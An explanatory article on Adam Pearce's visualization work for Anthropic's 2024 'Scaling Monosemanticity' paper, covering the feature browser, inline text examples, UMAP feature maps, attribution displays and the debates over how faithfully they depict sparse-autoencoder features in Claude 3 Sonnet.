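# Adam Pearce's visualization work for Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024)

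## What was "Scaling Monosemanticity", and which parts of it did Adam Pearce make?

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues), which broke the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial language model at the time, into millions of components called features. Many features match a concept a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a mistake in computer code. The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a neural network behaves by analyzing its internal computation. It appeared as a long web page with interactive figures. Adam Pearce, one of the study's 26 authors, worked mostly on the displays: the highlighted text examples throughout the page, the browser for inspecting single features, and the maps that place related features near each other.

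### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. Reading that list one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's earlier paper on the same method, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

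Both papers therefore use a different unit, the feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activity, or a particular mixture of many neurons. A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model could in principle store many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this idea the superposition hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues find it useful in practice but concede that it "still isn't that tested".

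The tool that finds the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network separate from the language model. It learns to rewrite the model's activity at a token as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the model's activity at one token, **x̂** is the SAE's copy of it, **b** is a fixed baseline vector, *F* is the number of features, and **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1. The feature's activation, *a*ᵢ(**x**), is how strongly it responds to that token. The SAE multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to the baseline. Activations are never negative, because the first half of the SAE computes a weighted sum of the numbers in **x** for each feature and sets any result below zero to zero.

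Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} a_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes every feature activation, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Without that penalty, the SAE could represent each token with thousands of features at once, and any one of them would be unlikely to mean much. The constant λ, which the team set to 5, controls how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. The team did not specify which concepts the SAE should learn.

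### The scale of the 2024 work

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, which they shorten to 1M, 4M and 34M. All three worked on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The team chose it partly because it takes less computation to work with than the alternatives and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts halfway through the model. Each feature has an ID made of the SAE's size and the feature's number within it. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is 34M/31164353.

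In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Together, the active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to about a third of it can't appear in any feature display. The team counted a feature as dead if it didn't activate over a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of features were dead in the 1M SAE, 35% in the 4M SAE and 65% in the 34M SAE, which leaves the largest SAE with only about 12 million live features.

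Steering means forcing a feature's activation to a chosen value while the model runs, to see how its output changes. For example, when the team forced a feature for coding errors to a high value, the model produced an error message for code that contained no bug.

### Why display was a research problem

An SAE gives each feature a direction and activations but no name. To find out what feature 31164353 represents, somebody has to read text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues call such passages dataset examples and list them among their primary tools for understanding features. No score can replace this reading. The training objective measures copying accuracy and sparsity, which are only a proxy for whether a feature makes sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a better numerical test and found none satisfactory, so they used a list of checks that began with manual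 inspection. Claude did some of this work in 2024 through automated ratings, but researchers and readers still got much of the evidence that features mean anything by looking at a display.

The 2024 team also used their displays to test a rival method, linear probes. For a few concepts, they built a probe direction by subtracting the model's activity on text without the concept from its activity on text with it. They then ran these directions through the same visualization pipeline as the features, and could not tell from the resulting examples what any of them stood for. The comparison was informal, and each probe was built from very few examples. Still, the display was part of the experiment, since the result was whether people could recognise a concept in the examples it showed.

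There are also too many features to inspect by hand. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 12 million live features, eight hours a day without a day off, would need more than eleven years. Claude can draft descriptions of features automatically, but Templeton and colleagues call exploration at this scale an open problem and say they do not solve it. Any interface to so many features has to let people check one quickly and help them find the ones worth checking.

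### What Anthropic had already built in 2023

Anthropic had addressed both needs before Pearce's work there, at a much smaller scale. In an October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer language model, analysing a part of it with 512 neurons. They published a searchable web interface for every feature from 90 SAE training runs. It showed passages on which a feature activates, the next tokens the feature makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when researchers switch the feature off. A second interface showed every feature active on each token of 25 sample passages. The paper also had an interactive plot of 4,608 features from two SAEs, laid out with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep nearby points close together.

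Brian Chen built the 2023 interface with support from Shan Carter, who managed the team. It replaced a much earlier version by Trenton Bricken. Carter produced the UMAP plots. Anthropic had therefore invented the feature browser and the feature map by the end of 2023, and Pearce did not co-author that paper.

The 2024 team worked with a larger SAE and a deeper model than the 2023 work had used. The 34M SAE has 256 times as many features as the largest SAE of 2023. In a one-layer network, a feature's effect on the output is close to a simple sum, which researchers can calculate directly from the weights. Claude 3 Sonnet has many more steps of computation between its middle layer and its output, so the team needed other methods to show what a feature does.

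Pearce's background was in newspaper graphics. FlowingData, a website about data visualization, describes Pearce as a New York Times graphics editor. In *2018 Chart Diary*, Pearce goes through a year of charts for the paper and hints at leaving it around the end of 2018. In August 2023, PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, published *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an interactive article by Pearce (first author), Ghandeharioun and colleagues that analyzed a tiny network that had learned a form of clock arithmetic.

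### Who made what in 2024

Templeton and colleagues end their paper with an author contributions statement, and nearly everything known about Pearce's part comes from it. It is detailed, often naming people for individual figures and tools. It is also the team's own account, and it does not divide up joint work. The entries that bear on the displays are these:

| Part of the work | Who made it |
|---|---|
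| Feature visualization frontend | Chen and Pearce |
| Inline examples and feature browser | Pearce and Chen |
| Visualizations of attributions | Chen and Pearce |
| Feature neighbourhood visualization | Pearce |
| UMAP layouts, clustering of features, interactive UMAP | Pearce, with support from Hoagy Cunningham |
| Nearest-neighbour search for related features | Pearce and Cunningham |
| Annotated neighbourhood figures | Adam Jermyn (first drafts); Pearce and Carter (heavy revision) |
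| Pipeline for rendering the paper and its interactive figures | Craig Citro and Pearce |
| Overall visual style | Carter, Pearce and Chris Olah |
| Scaling the feature visualizations to millions of features | Adly Templeton, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Conerly |
| Specificity diagrams | Nick Turner and Olah, with support from Carter |
| Steering interface | Jack Lindsey, with assistance from Marcus; speed improvements by Conerly |

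Chen and Pearce share the credit for the pages and examples that show a reader a single feature. The statement lists the frontend under infrastructure, and the inline examples and the browser under diagrams. The examples and browser probably grew out of the frontend, though the statement does not connect them. Chen's name comes first in one entry and Pearce's in the other, so the order doesn't show who did more. Chen had also built the 2023 interface, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2024 browser as Pearce's invention, though there is no way to tell how much of it comes from Chen's earlier design.

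The frontend is only the part that runs in the reader's web browser. The data it displays comes from running the SAE over a large body of text and recording, for each of millions of features, the passages that activate it most and a sample of passages that activate it less. Templeton, Marcus and Conerly made the visualizations work at that scale, and Marcus also provided the infrastructure that generates them.

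Pearce's individual credit is clearest for the displays of how features relate to one another. The neighbourhood visualization, which shows the features closest in direction to a chosen one, is the only figure in the list under Pearce's name alone. This work also included the nearest-neighbour search, which starts from a known feature and looks for others that point in almost the same direction. The statement lists it among the team's methods for finding features. Other people did most of the interpretation of the maps. Cunningham, Jermyn and Callum McDougall did the preliminary exploration of neighbourhoods, and Jermyn picked out the regions of interest in the paper's examples.

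The attribution displays show quick estimates of how much each active feature pushed the model towards one output over another. On two test prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared attribution and activation strength with the effect of removing each feature. The correlation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation, so a reader who sees only the most strongly active features may miss those that mattered to the answer. Chen and Pearce developed visualizations for attributions, while Emmanuel Ameisen and Carter made the paper's figures sorting features by activation and by attribution. Chen alone made the version of the inline examples that highlights the effects of removing a feature.

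Two other entries credit Pearce with work on the page as a whole. He and Citro developed the pipeline that rendered the paper and its interactive visualizations, and he helped Carter and Olah guide the visual style. It is impossible to tell how much of the page's look comes from that help, because Carter's name also appears repeatedly in the list of diagrams, often for reworking figures that others had drafted.

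The most direct evidence that a feature is named correctly is in figures made mainly by people other than Pearce. Turner and Olah drew the diagrams of specificity, which is how reliably a concept is present in the text when the feature named after it is active. Lindsey built the steering interface, led the steering experiments, and made the diagrams of the results with Carter and Turner.

Pearce has made no known public statement about the 2024 displays. The earlier work is better documented in this respect. The New York Times diary explains design decisions chart by chart, and Pearce and Ghandeharioun (2023) introduced the Google article to readers of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, in *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*. For the Anthropic displays, there is a list of tasks but no explanation of the reasons behind them.

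## What does a reader see on opening the Golden Gate Bridge feature?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, is the first of four that Templeton and colleagues examine closely. A reader of the paper sees five snippets of text under the feature's name and ID. Each snippet is about a hundred characters long, and most begin or end in the middle of a word. The background colour of each token shows how strongly the feature activates on it, from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. In one snippet, a traveller hopes to see the bridge before sunset, and another looks like film dialogue about a fort.

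Without the colour, a reader couldn't tell whether the feature responds to the bridge, to San Francisco or to travel writing in general. But the edges of the coloured patches may not match the tokens that Claude reads, because Anthropic used a simplified tokenizer in the publication, partly for competitive reasons.

The five snippets come from the 20 text inputs that activate the feature most strongly. The team calls them representative but gives no rule for choosing them. All five contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so a reader can't tell from them alone whether the feature responds to the bridge or only to its English name. The snippets for another feature, "Monuments and popular tourist attractions" (1M/887839), are better evidence in this respect because they mention the pyramids, the Alamo, the Louvre and the San Diego Zoo, which have no distinctive word in common.

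The team dealt with the problem by testing the feature on other languages and on an image. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they show, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also ranked first for a picture of the bridge, after the team filtered out features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features respond strongly to many images whatever the subject. A reader learns from these tests, not from the five snippets, that the feature responds to more than an English phrase.

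The inline display also shows only one feature at a time. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", this feature is the most active. The next four most active features respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A reader who sees an orange word can easily mistake the displayed feature for the model's whole response to that word.

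### The page behind the feature ID

Clicking the ID opens the feature browser, which Pearce and Chen made. It shows a larger set of dataset examples for the same feature, including passages that activate it only weakly. To choose the examples, the team divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into bands of equal width and took a random sample from each.

A reader can see how the feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. At the top, nearly every passage refers to the bridge. Further down, passages also refer to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. A plain random sample would show less of this range because strong activations are rare, so the feature would activate only weakly on most of the passages.

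Templeton and colleagues treat the strongest activations as the most extreme examples of whatever the feature represents. Because any one feature is inactive on almost every token, they collect only passages where it is active. A reader therefore can't use these examples to find text about the bridge that the feature missed. The team had trouble measuring sensitivity, their term for how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its name, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. They add that many features may represent something more specific than their visualizations show.

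The Wikipedia sentences are a basic check of sensitivity, but there are only a handful, all about the bridge itself. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong within weeks of the paper, a critic suggested a larger check: searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature activates each time. If the feature often didn't activate, its name would be too broad.

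Readers could also scroll down in the browser to view 1,000 randomly selected features from each of the three SAEs. The team chose the four features in this part of the paper for their straightforward meanings, so a random selection gives a fairer impression of how much sense a typical feature makes. It is still a tiny sample, at fewer than one in 10,000 of the live features in the largest SAE. The random selection may not have been there from the start. One reader remembered clicking on a feature shortly after release and finding only a job advertisement, though this could equally reflect a temporary fault.

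### Where the examples come from

In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues say they took the text examples from two standard research datasets: Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, without its "books3" portion. They say they did not use Anthropic's internal training data. In the main text they describe the top 20 inputs as coming from "our SAE dataset", but the appendix is more specific and probably right.

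Neither collection includes the conversations between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, so the team warns that the examples may give a poor picture of features that focus on such conversations. For example, feature 1M/80091 responds especially reliably to prompts in Claude's chat format, and the team suspects that it helps to represent Claude's assistant persona. When they forced it to minus two times its maximum, the model dropped the persona and answered more like a person. Yet its dataset examples include a job interview, lines for a game character and a remark by a secretary. Someone who saw only those examples might conclude that the feature was about the layout of scripts.

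The image examples have a different weakness because the team picked them by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, a library of freely licensed media. They can show that a feature responds to a certain kind of picture, even though the SAEs were trained only on text, but not how often it responds to pictures of other things.

The team also left some material out because it was unpleasant. One feature responds to text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, and it had the strongest attribution when Claude began to refuse a request for help making methamphetamine. The paper doesn't link to examples of this feature, which is understandable, but it means readers can't check the team's description of an important feature.

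The strongest examples for features about racism and other forms of bias can make the concept look cruder than it is. The team noted that weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. They kept most of these features out of the main text because the strongest examples are so offensive.

### How well does the name fit?

Templeton and colleagues tested the names of their four features by measuring specificity. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, roughly 1,000 activations of each feature, drawn from the data on which they had trained the SAE. Opus compared each passage with the proposed description and gave it a score:

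| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or relates to a part of the passage away from the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or relates to the words near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers checked some scores by hand, then plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. Opus rated all of the strong activations highly consistent with the description, and scores fell as activations became weaker.

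The team offers several possible reasons for the fall. Claude may use the strength of a feature to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have failed to separate two concepts cleanly. Features whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another. The feature's name may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows up at low strength.

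A reader can reasonably ignore the weak examples if they come from interference, since they are then mostly noise, but if the feature's name is wrong, they are the best clue to a better one. For example, the "transit infrastructure" feature (1M/3) responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but it also responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. This could be an accident, or the feature could represent something more general about passing through things, and the examples alone aren't enough to tell which.

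The high scores also come from four features that the team chose because they were easy to describe, and the team says they are not representative. The team scored randomly chosen features the same way and found them significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons. That is good evidence for using features instead of neurons, but it doesn't show that a typical feature's name fits as well as "Golden Gate Bridge" does.

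### The dispute over the strongest examples

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the LessWrong critic accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations but objects that such activations are unusual. The critic reads the team's graph as showing that the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge on a median activation and that the name fits fewer than 10% of all activations. The critic compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water can do in extreme cases but misses most of what it is.

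The 10% figure is a rough estimate by eye, but the complaint about the display doesn't depend on the exact number. Bands of equal width give rare, strong activations much more space than their share of cases, and the browser page didn't tell readers how large that share was. The critic would have preferred deciles, which divide the activations into ten groups of equal size, or at least a label on each band, such as "Subsample Interval 2 (0.4% of activations)".

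An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose a feature activates 1,000 times, as follows:

| Strength | Number of activations | Share of cases | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 90 | 9% | 31% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 7% |

Suppose the page divides the range of activation strengths into five bands of equal width and shows five passages from each band that isn't empty. Two bands are empty, so the reader sees 15 passages, ten of them from the strongest 10% of activations. If the feature's name fits only that 10%, it would appear to fit two-thirds of the time when it really fits a tenth of the time. If the page used deciles instead, nine of the ten groups would contain only activations of strength 1, and the reader would think the name usually doesn't fit.

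The team say in the paper that specificity falls, but that they are not too worried about it, because very weak activations are probably not very meaningful and the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They add that setting activations below some threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's copy much less accurate. This is a reasonable argument for treating some of the weak activity as noise, although they don't give the threshold or say how much of the activity falls below it.

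A commenter on the LessWrong post agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum activation alone, but thought it was also a mistake to count every activation equally, and proposed weighting each one by its strength. In the invented example, the total activation is 900 + 450 + 100 = 1,450, and the strongest 100 cases contribute 550 of it. They are 10% of cases but 38% of total activation, so the name looks much better with weighting, though 62% of the activation still comes from cases it doesn't fit.

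Weak activations also aren't always safe to ignore. The same commenter pointed out that removing them harms a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does. The commenter also raised the possibility that several weakly active features could together represent something like deception, which a person who looked only at each feature's strongest examples would miss.

The critic suggested in response that researchers could hide activations below about half of a feature's maximum. The display would be easier to read, since the activations still visible would probably match the feature's name. But in the invented example, this would also hide 90% of the cases and most of the total activation. The critic wanted to know how many tokens have any feature above such a threshold, because if few do, the remaining display would account for little of what the model was doing.

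How much this matters depends on what someone uses the feature for. Steering uses high activations, where the feature's name fits. An alarm that shut a system down whenever the "code error" feature was active would be much less reliable. The critic expects it to go off for many things other than code errors. Raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

The critic has the better case about the browser. Both sides agree that the name suits the weak activations less well than the strong ones, and a reader can't judge how serious the mismatch is without knowing how common each kind is. The team had already plotted this feature's distribution, so adding a percentage to each band would have been a small change.

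Researchers have continued to define features by their strongest examples. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on a different SAE design, assumes that the passages that activate a feature most strongly show its core meaning. It then asks a language model whether other passages that activate the feature fit that meaning. This could catch a misleading name, but only if some of those passages activate the feature weakly.

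### What the examples can't show

Even with a percentage on every band, the page would only show what activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues warn that, in principle, "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function". This feature might respond to the bridge without affecting what Claude writes.

To find out, the team steered the model. When they forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The public could try this behaviour for 24 hours in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). Forcing the transit feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The team had named both features from text that activates them, then steered the model on prompts where they were inactive. Each name therefore predicted behaviour that the examples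 did not contain, which is strong evidence that it captures part of what the feature does.

But ten times the maximum is far beyond anything in the text the team examined. They report that steering usually needs values outside the observed range to produce interesting results, perhaps because a feature normally works together with several related ones. The critic also noticed this, and contrasted the team's choice with steering at a tenth of the maximum. The experiment supports the feature's name at high activations, where the dataset examples were already convincing, but doesn't show what the feature contributes at low activations, which are the most common if the critic has read the graph correctly.

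## How did the figures show relations between features?

The inline examples and the browser show one feature at a time. To show how features relate, Templeton and colleagues published maps of features with similar directions and lists of features that pushed the model towards the same answer. Two features can have similar directions without contributing to the same answer, and vice versa, so readers need to know which relation a figure shows.

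### From a direction to a point on the map

A feature's direction is what the feature adds to the model's activity when it is active. If two features have similar directions, they change the activity in similar ways, and the later layers of the model receive much the same signal from both. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

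The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the top is 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which means they are about 16 degrees apart. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the top is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. Doubling either vector doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on their directions.

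To build a neighbourhood, the team started from one feature and found the others with the highest cosine similarity to it. All three SAEs had learned to reconstruct activations from the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so their feature directions belong to the same space and the team could search them together.

Each direction still has far too many entries to plot, so UMAP reduces them to two. While at Google, Pearce had explained this algorithm to the public in *Understanding UMAP*, an interactive article written with Andy Coenen. According to the article, UMAP draws a radius around each point and connects points whose radii overlap. The radius depends on how far away the point's nearest neighbours are, so it is shorter in crowded regions. Connections get weaker as the radius grows, but every point stays connected to at least its closest neighbour. UMAP then arranges the points in two dimensions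 so that their connections resemble the original ones as closely as possible.

The team found that automatically written labels let them see at a glance what a feature was probably about. Pearce also clustered the features. The credits describe this as clustering "the dictionary vectors", which are the features' full directions, so the groups probably don't depend on where UMAP placed the points.

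### What the published neighbourhoods show

The paper examines three neighbourhoods in detail. Features for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, surround the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are less similar to it, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are even less similar. The team concludes that "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". Distance here refers to the cosine similarity between the features' full directions, not to distance on the screen.

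The immunology neighbourhood divides into clusters. One is about weakened immune systems. On one side of it are particular diseases, then immune responses, then organs. On the other side are microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, followed by techniques such as vaccination. A separate cluster concerns immunity in the legal or social sense.

In the third neighbourhood, around a feature for inner conflict, a region about balancing tradeoffs is next to one about opposing principles and legal conflict. A region about reluctance and guilt is farther away, and the neighbourhood has no clean clusters.

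Readers could explore other neighbourhoods in the interactive version. A reader called skybrian counted eleven features with maps and found the sycophancy feature's neighbours particularly interesting (*Extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes). Eleven starting points is very few for SAEs with millions of features. The team reports that closeness in direction "consistently" brings up related features, but the evidence they describe is their own reading of examples. A stronger test would have asked people to compare a feature's neighbours with randomly picked features, without telling them which were which.

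### One San Francisco feature becomes eleven

Plotting the three SAEs together shows what the team calls feature splitting, which a map of any one of them could not show. The 1M SAE has a single "San Francisco" feature in this neighbourhood. Near it are two features from the 4M SAE and eleven from the 34M SAE, each for something more specific.

| SAE | Live features | San Francisco features |
|---|---|---|
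| 1M | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4M | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | about 12 million | 11 |

In this example, the number of San Francisco features grows roughly in line with the number of live features, though one case isn't enough to show that concepts generally split at that rate. The neighbourhood also shows a change other than splitting as SAEs get bigger. It contains a group of earthquake features from the 4M and 34M SAEs, but the team found nothing corresponding to them among the nearest features in the 1M SAE.

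"Splitting" is a slightly misleading word, because the team trained the SAEs separately and no feature actually divided into others. They inferred the relationship from the features' similar directions and related meanings. Whether Claude has one San Francisco feature or eleven depends on the size of the SAE, which makes it hard to treat features as a fixed list of the model's concepts.

The model may represent a concept that is missing from the map. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M SAE. They estimate that an SAE would need around a billion live features to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent such a concept by combining features. For example, one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out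 New York City.

In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post published two days after the paper, Burget (2024) thought that plotting the SAEs together showed feature splitting clearly, and had never considered comparing SAEs this way. Anthropic had already put two SAEs on one UMAP plot in 2023, but with only a few thousand features.

### How far to trust the map

Joseph Bloom, a developer of SAELens, a software library for working with SAEs, replied to Burget that the main problem with UMAP plots is "the risk of arbitrariness". Bloom wanted better measures of their quality. The complaint is about the flattened plot, where the positions of features depend on UMAP's settings and partly on chance. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.96 have that similarity however they are drawn.

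Years earlier, Coenen and Pearce had warned that the relative sizes of clusters in a UMAP plot mean essentially nothing and that the distances between them are likely to be meaningless. Random noise can also look clustered, especially when UMAP considers only a few neighbours for each point. They recommend making several plots with different settings, which is good advice for someone making a map but little help to a reader who is given only one. They also say that UMAP's results are strikingly similar from run to run, so the layout is not entirely arbitrary.

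Cluster sizes can mislead because of the way UMAP chooses its radius. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) made two artificial clusters of 500 points, one spread ten times as widely as the other. UMAP drew them at about the same size and density. So if one cluster on a feature map looks larger than another, that isn't evidence that it covers a broader range of meanings.

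Long distances on the map may also tell readers little because the features themselves are often almost equally far apart. The distance between two directions of length 1 is √(2 − 2*c*), where *c* is their cosine similarity, so two directions at right angles are about 1.41 apart. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, and found that the average similarity between features, ignoring sign, was between 0.033 and 0.040. Two features with a similarity of 0.04 are 1.39 apart, so most of these features are almost equally far from one another. Geneformer isn't a language model, but the superposition hypothesis predicts nearly perpendicular features in Claude too. A neighbourhood map is a less extreme case because the team chose its features for their closeness to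 one centre, but the real distances on its far side may still differ little.

*Ptolemy* (2026) gives the sensible reading of distance in its description of a UMAP map of data analyses, where points far apart are "unrelated", but never "twice as unrelated" as some other pair. Parts of the Anthropic paper go too far by that standard. The team describes the legal and social cluster in the immunology figure as "quite separated from the rest". The figure is good evidence that the cluster is distinct, but the width of the gap doesn't show how different it is. The team could have settled that by using the feature directions it had to calculate an average cosine similarity between the clusters.

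Many researchers make the same mistake. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers that used methods of this kind in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026). They judged UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters but not for comparing distances or densities. Of the four most common methods, UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, and the pattern persisted in papers published after Coenen and Pearce's 2019 guide.

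UMAP is supposed to preserve short distances. Lause, Berens and Kobak tested this on single-cell data in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024). They were answering critics who had forced such data into the shape of an elephant and found that the elephant preserved distances between cell types as well as UMAP did, or better. Lause and colleagues confirmed this result but thought the critics had used the wrong test. They looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the UMAP plot and found that fewer than 40% were among its true ten nearest. Yet they could correctly identify a cell's type from its neighbours on the plot more than 90% of the time.

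If feature maps behave similarly, a reader can trust that the area around the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly about San Francisco, but shouldn't assume that the closest point is the most similar feature. A ranked list of cosine similarities is better for finding that feature. Lause and colleagues recommend using such plots to form hypotheses and then checking them in the original data. This is a reasonable way to use the Anthropic maps, and it addresses much of Bloom's concern.

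Later researchers have built a check for UMAP's distortions into the display. In 2025, Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, presented SAE Semantic Explorer, which pairs a UMAP plot with a graph called a ball mapper. To make the graph, the software covers the features with overlapping balls in the full space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. Clicking on a feature in the UMAP plot highlights its three nearest neighbours. In one example, UMAP distorted the closeness of two features about music albums that were true nearest neighbours, but the graph kept them in the same node.

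The second view also has weaknesses. Its graph changes with the size of the balls. The tool selects features by matching a person's chosen concepts against machine-written descriptions, so a bad description can put the wrong feature in both views. Still, when the two views disagree, readers know to check.

Neither view shows which features are active at the same time. Two features can point in similar directions but rarely activate on the same token. Kendiukhov built a separate graph of Geneformer's features, linking those that were active together more often than chance would predict, and found 141 groups across the model's 18 layers. Many had a clear biological theme, such as cell division or immune signalling.

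### Features that push towards the same answer

Features can also be related because they contribute to the same output. The team gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct answer is Sacramento, and reaching it seems to require working out the team, then the state, then the capital. The Kobe Bryant feature and the feature for capital cities both contribute to the answer, but they have little in common as concepts, so there is no reason to expect them near each other on a map.

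The most direct way to find such features is ablation, which means setting one feature's activation to zero at one token and seeing how the output changes. This requires a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token, and there can be hundreds at each. Attribution is a cheaper estimate:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

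Here ℓ is the score the model gives a possible next token. Albany was the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The gradient, ∇, describes how quickly the gap between the two scores would change if the model's activity at that point shifted slightly in a given direction. Combining it with the feature's direction **d**ᵢ gives the effect per unit of activation, and multiplying by the activation *a*ᵢ gives the estimated total effect.

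If a feature has an activation of 10 and each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the gap, its attribution is 0.1. If another has an activation of only 2 but each unit adds 0.5, its attribution is 1. Sorting by attribution therefore ranks the second feature higher, although its activation is lower.

On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the five features with the largest measured effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They were also the top five by attribution, in a slightly different order. By activation, however, the Lakers feature ranked 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. The ten most active features included only three of the ten with the largest effects, while the ten with the highest attribution included eight.

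The sort order therefore determines whether a reader learns that the model represented the intermediate steps. Few people would read down to the 70th item in a list, and the features above it wouldn't suggest that anything was missing. Chen and Pearce developed visualizations for attributions, but others made the paper's sorted lists.

Sorting features by attribution rather than activation made less difference on another prompt, in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to identify how he feels. Both methods ranked a feature for wanting to be alone first, leaving aside features that respond to the start of any text. Attribution ranked a feature for sadness next, while activation ranked features for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone" next.

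The team also checked whether the California feature was active only because it is connected with Kobe Bryant. They changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is Boston. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This is good evidence that the method finds features relevant to the question being asked.

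The method doesn't always work so neatly, and the team calls the Kobe Bryant case "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, it sometimes brought up features about trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, it found mostly features for the input or the output and no interesting steps between them. The team suspects that in those cases most of the computation happens before or after the middle layer.

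Other researchers have also ranked features by their connection with a model's output. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for models that sort text into categories. For each feature, the tool calculates, for instance, what share of the texts that activate it are science articles that the model labelled as business. A user can then rank the features by that share. The ranking reflects a correlation over many texts rather than an estimate of what caused one answer, so it can point to a likely source of errors but doesn't show that the feature caused them. Five PhD students who tried the tool generally found the rankings helpful but also asked for ways to study several related features together.

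Attribution shows only part of how features relate. All the features in the Kobe Bryant example come from the same layer, and the list gives each one's effect on the answer but not on the others. The figure doesn't establish a chain from the Lakers to California to Sacramento, though a reader can easily imagine one. In 2025, Anthropic tried to trace such links with attribution graphs.

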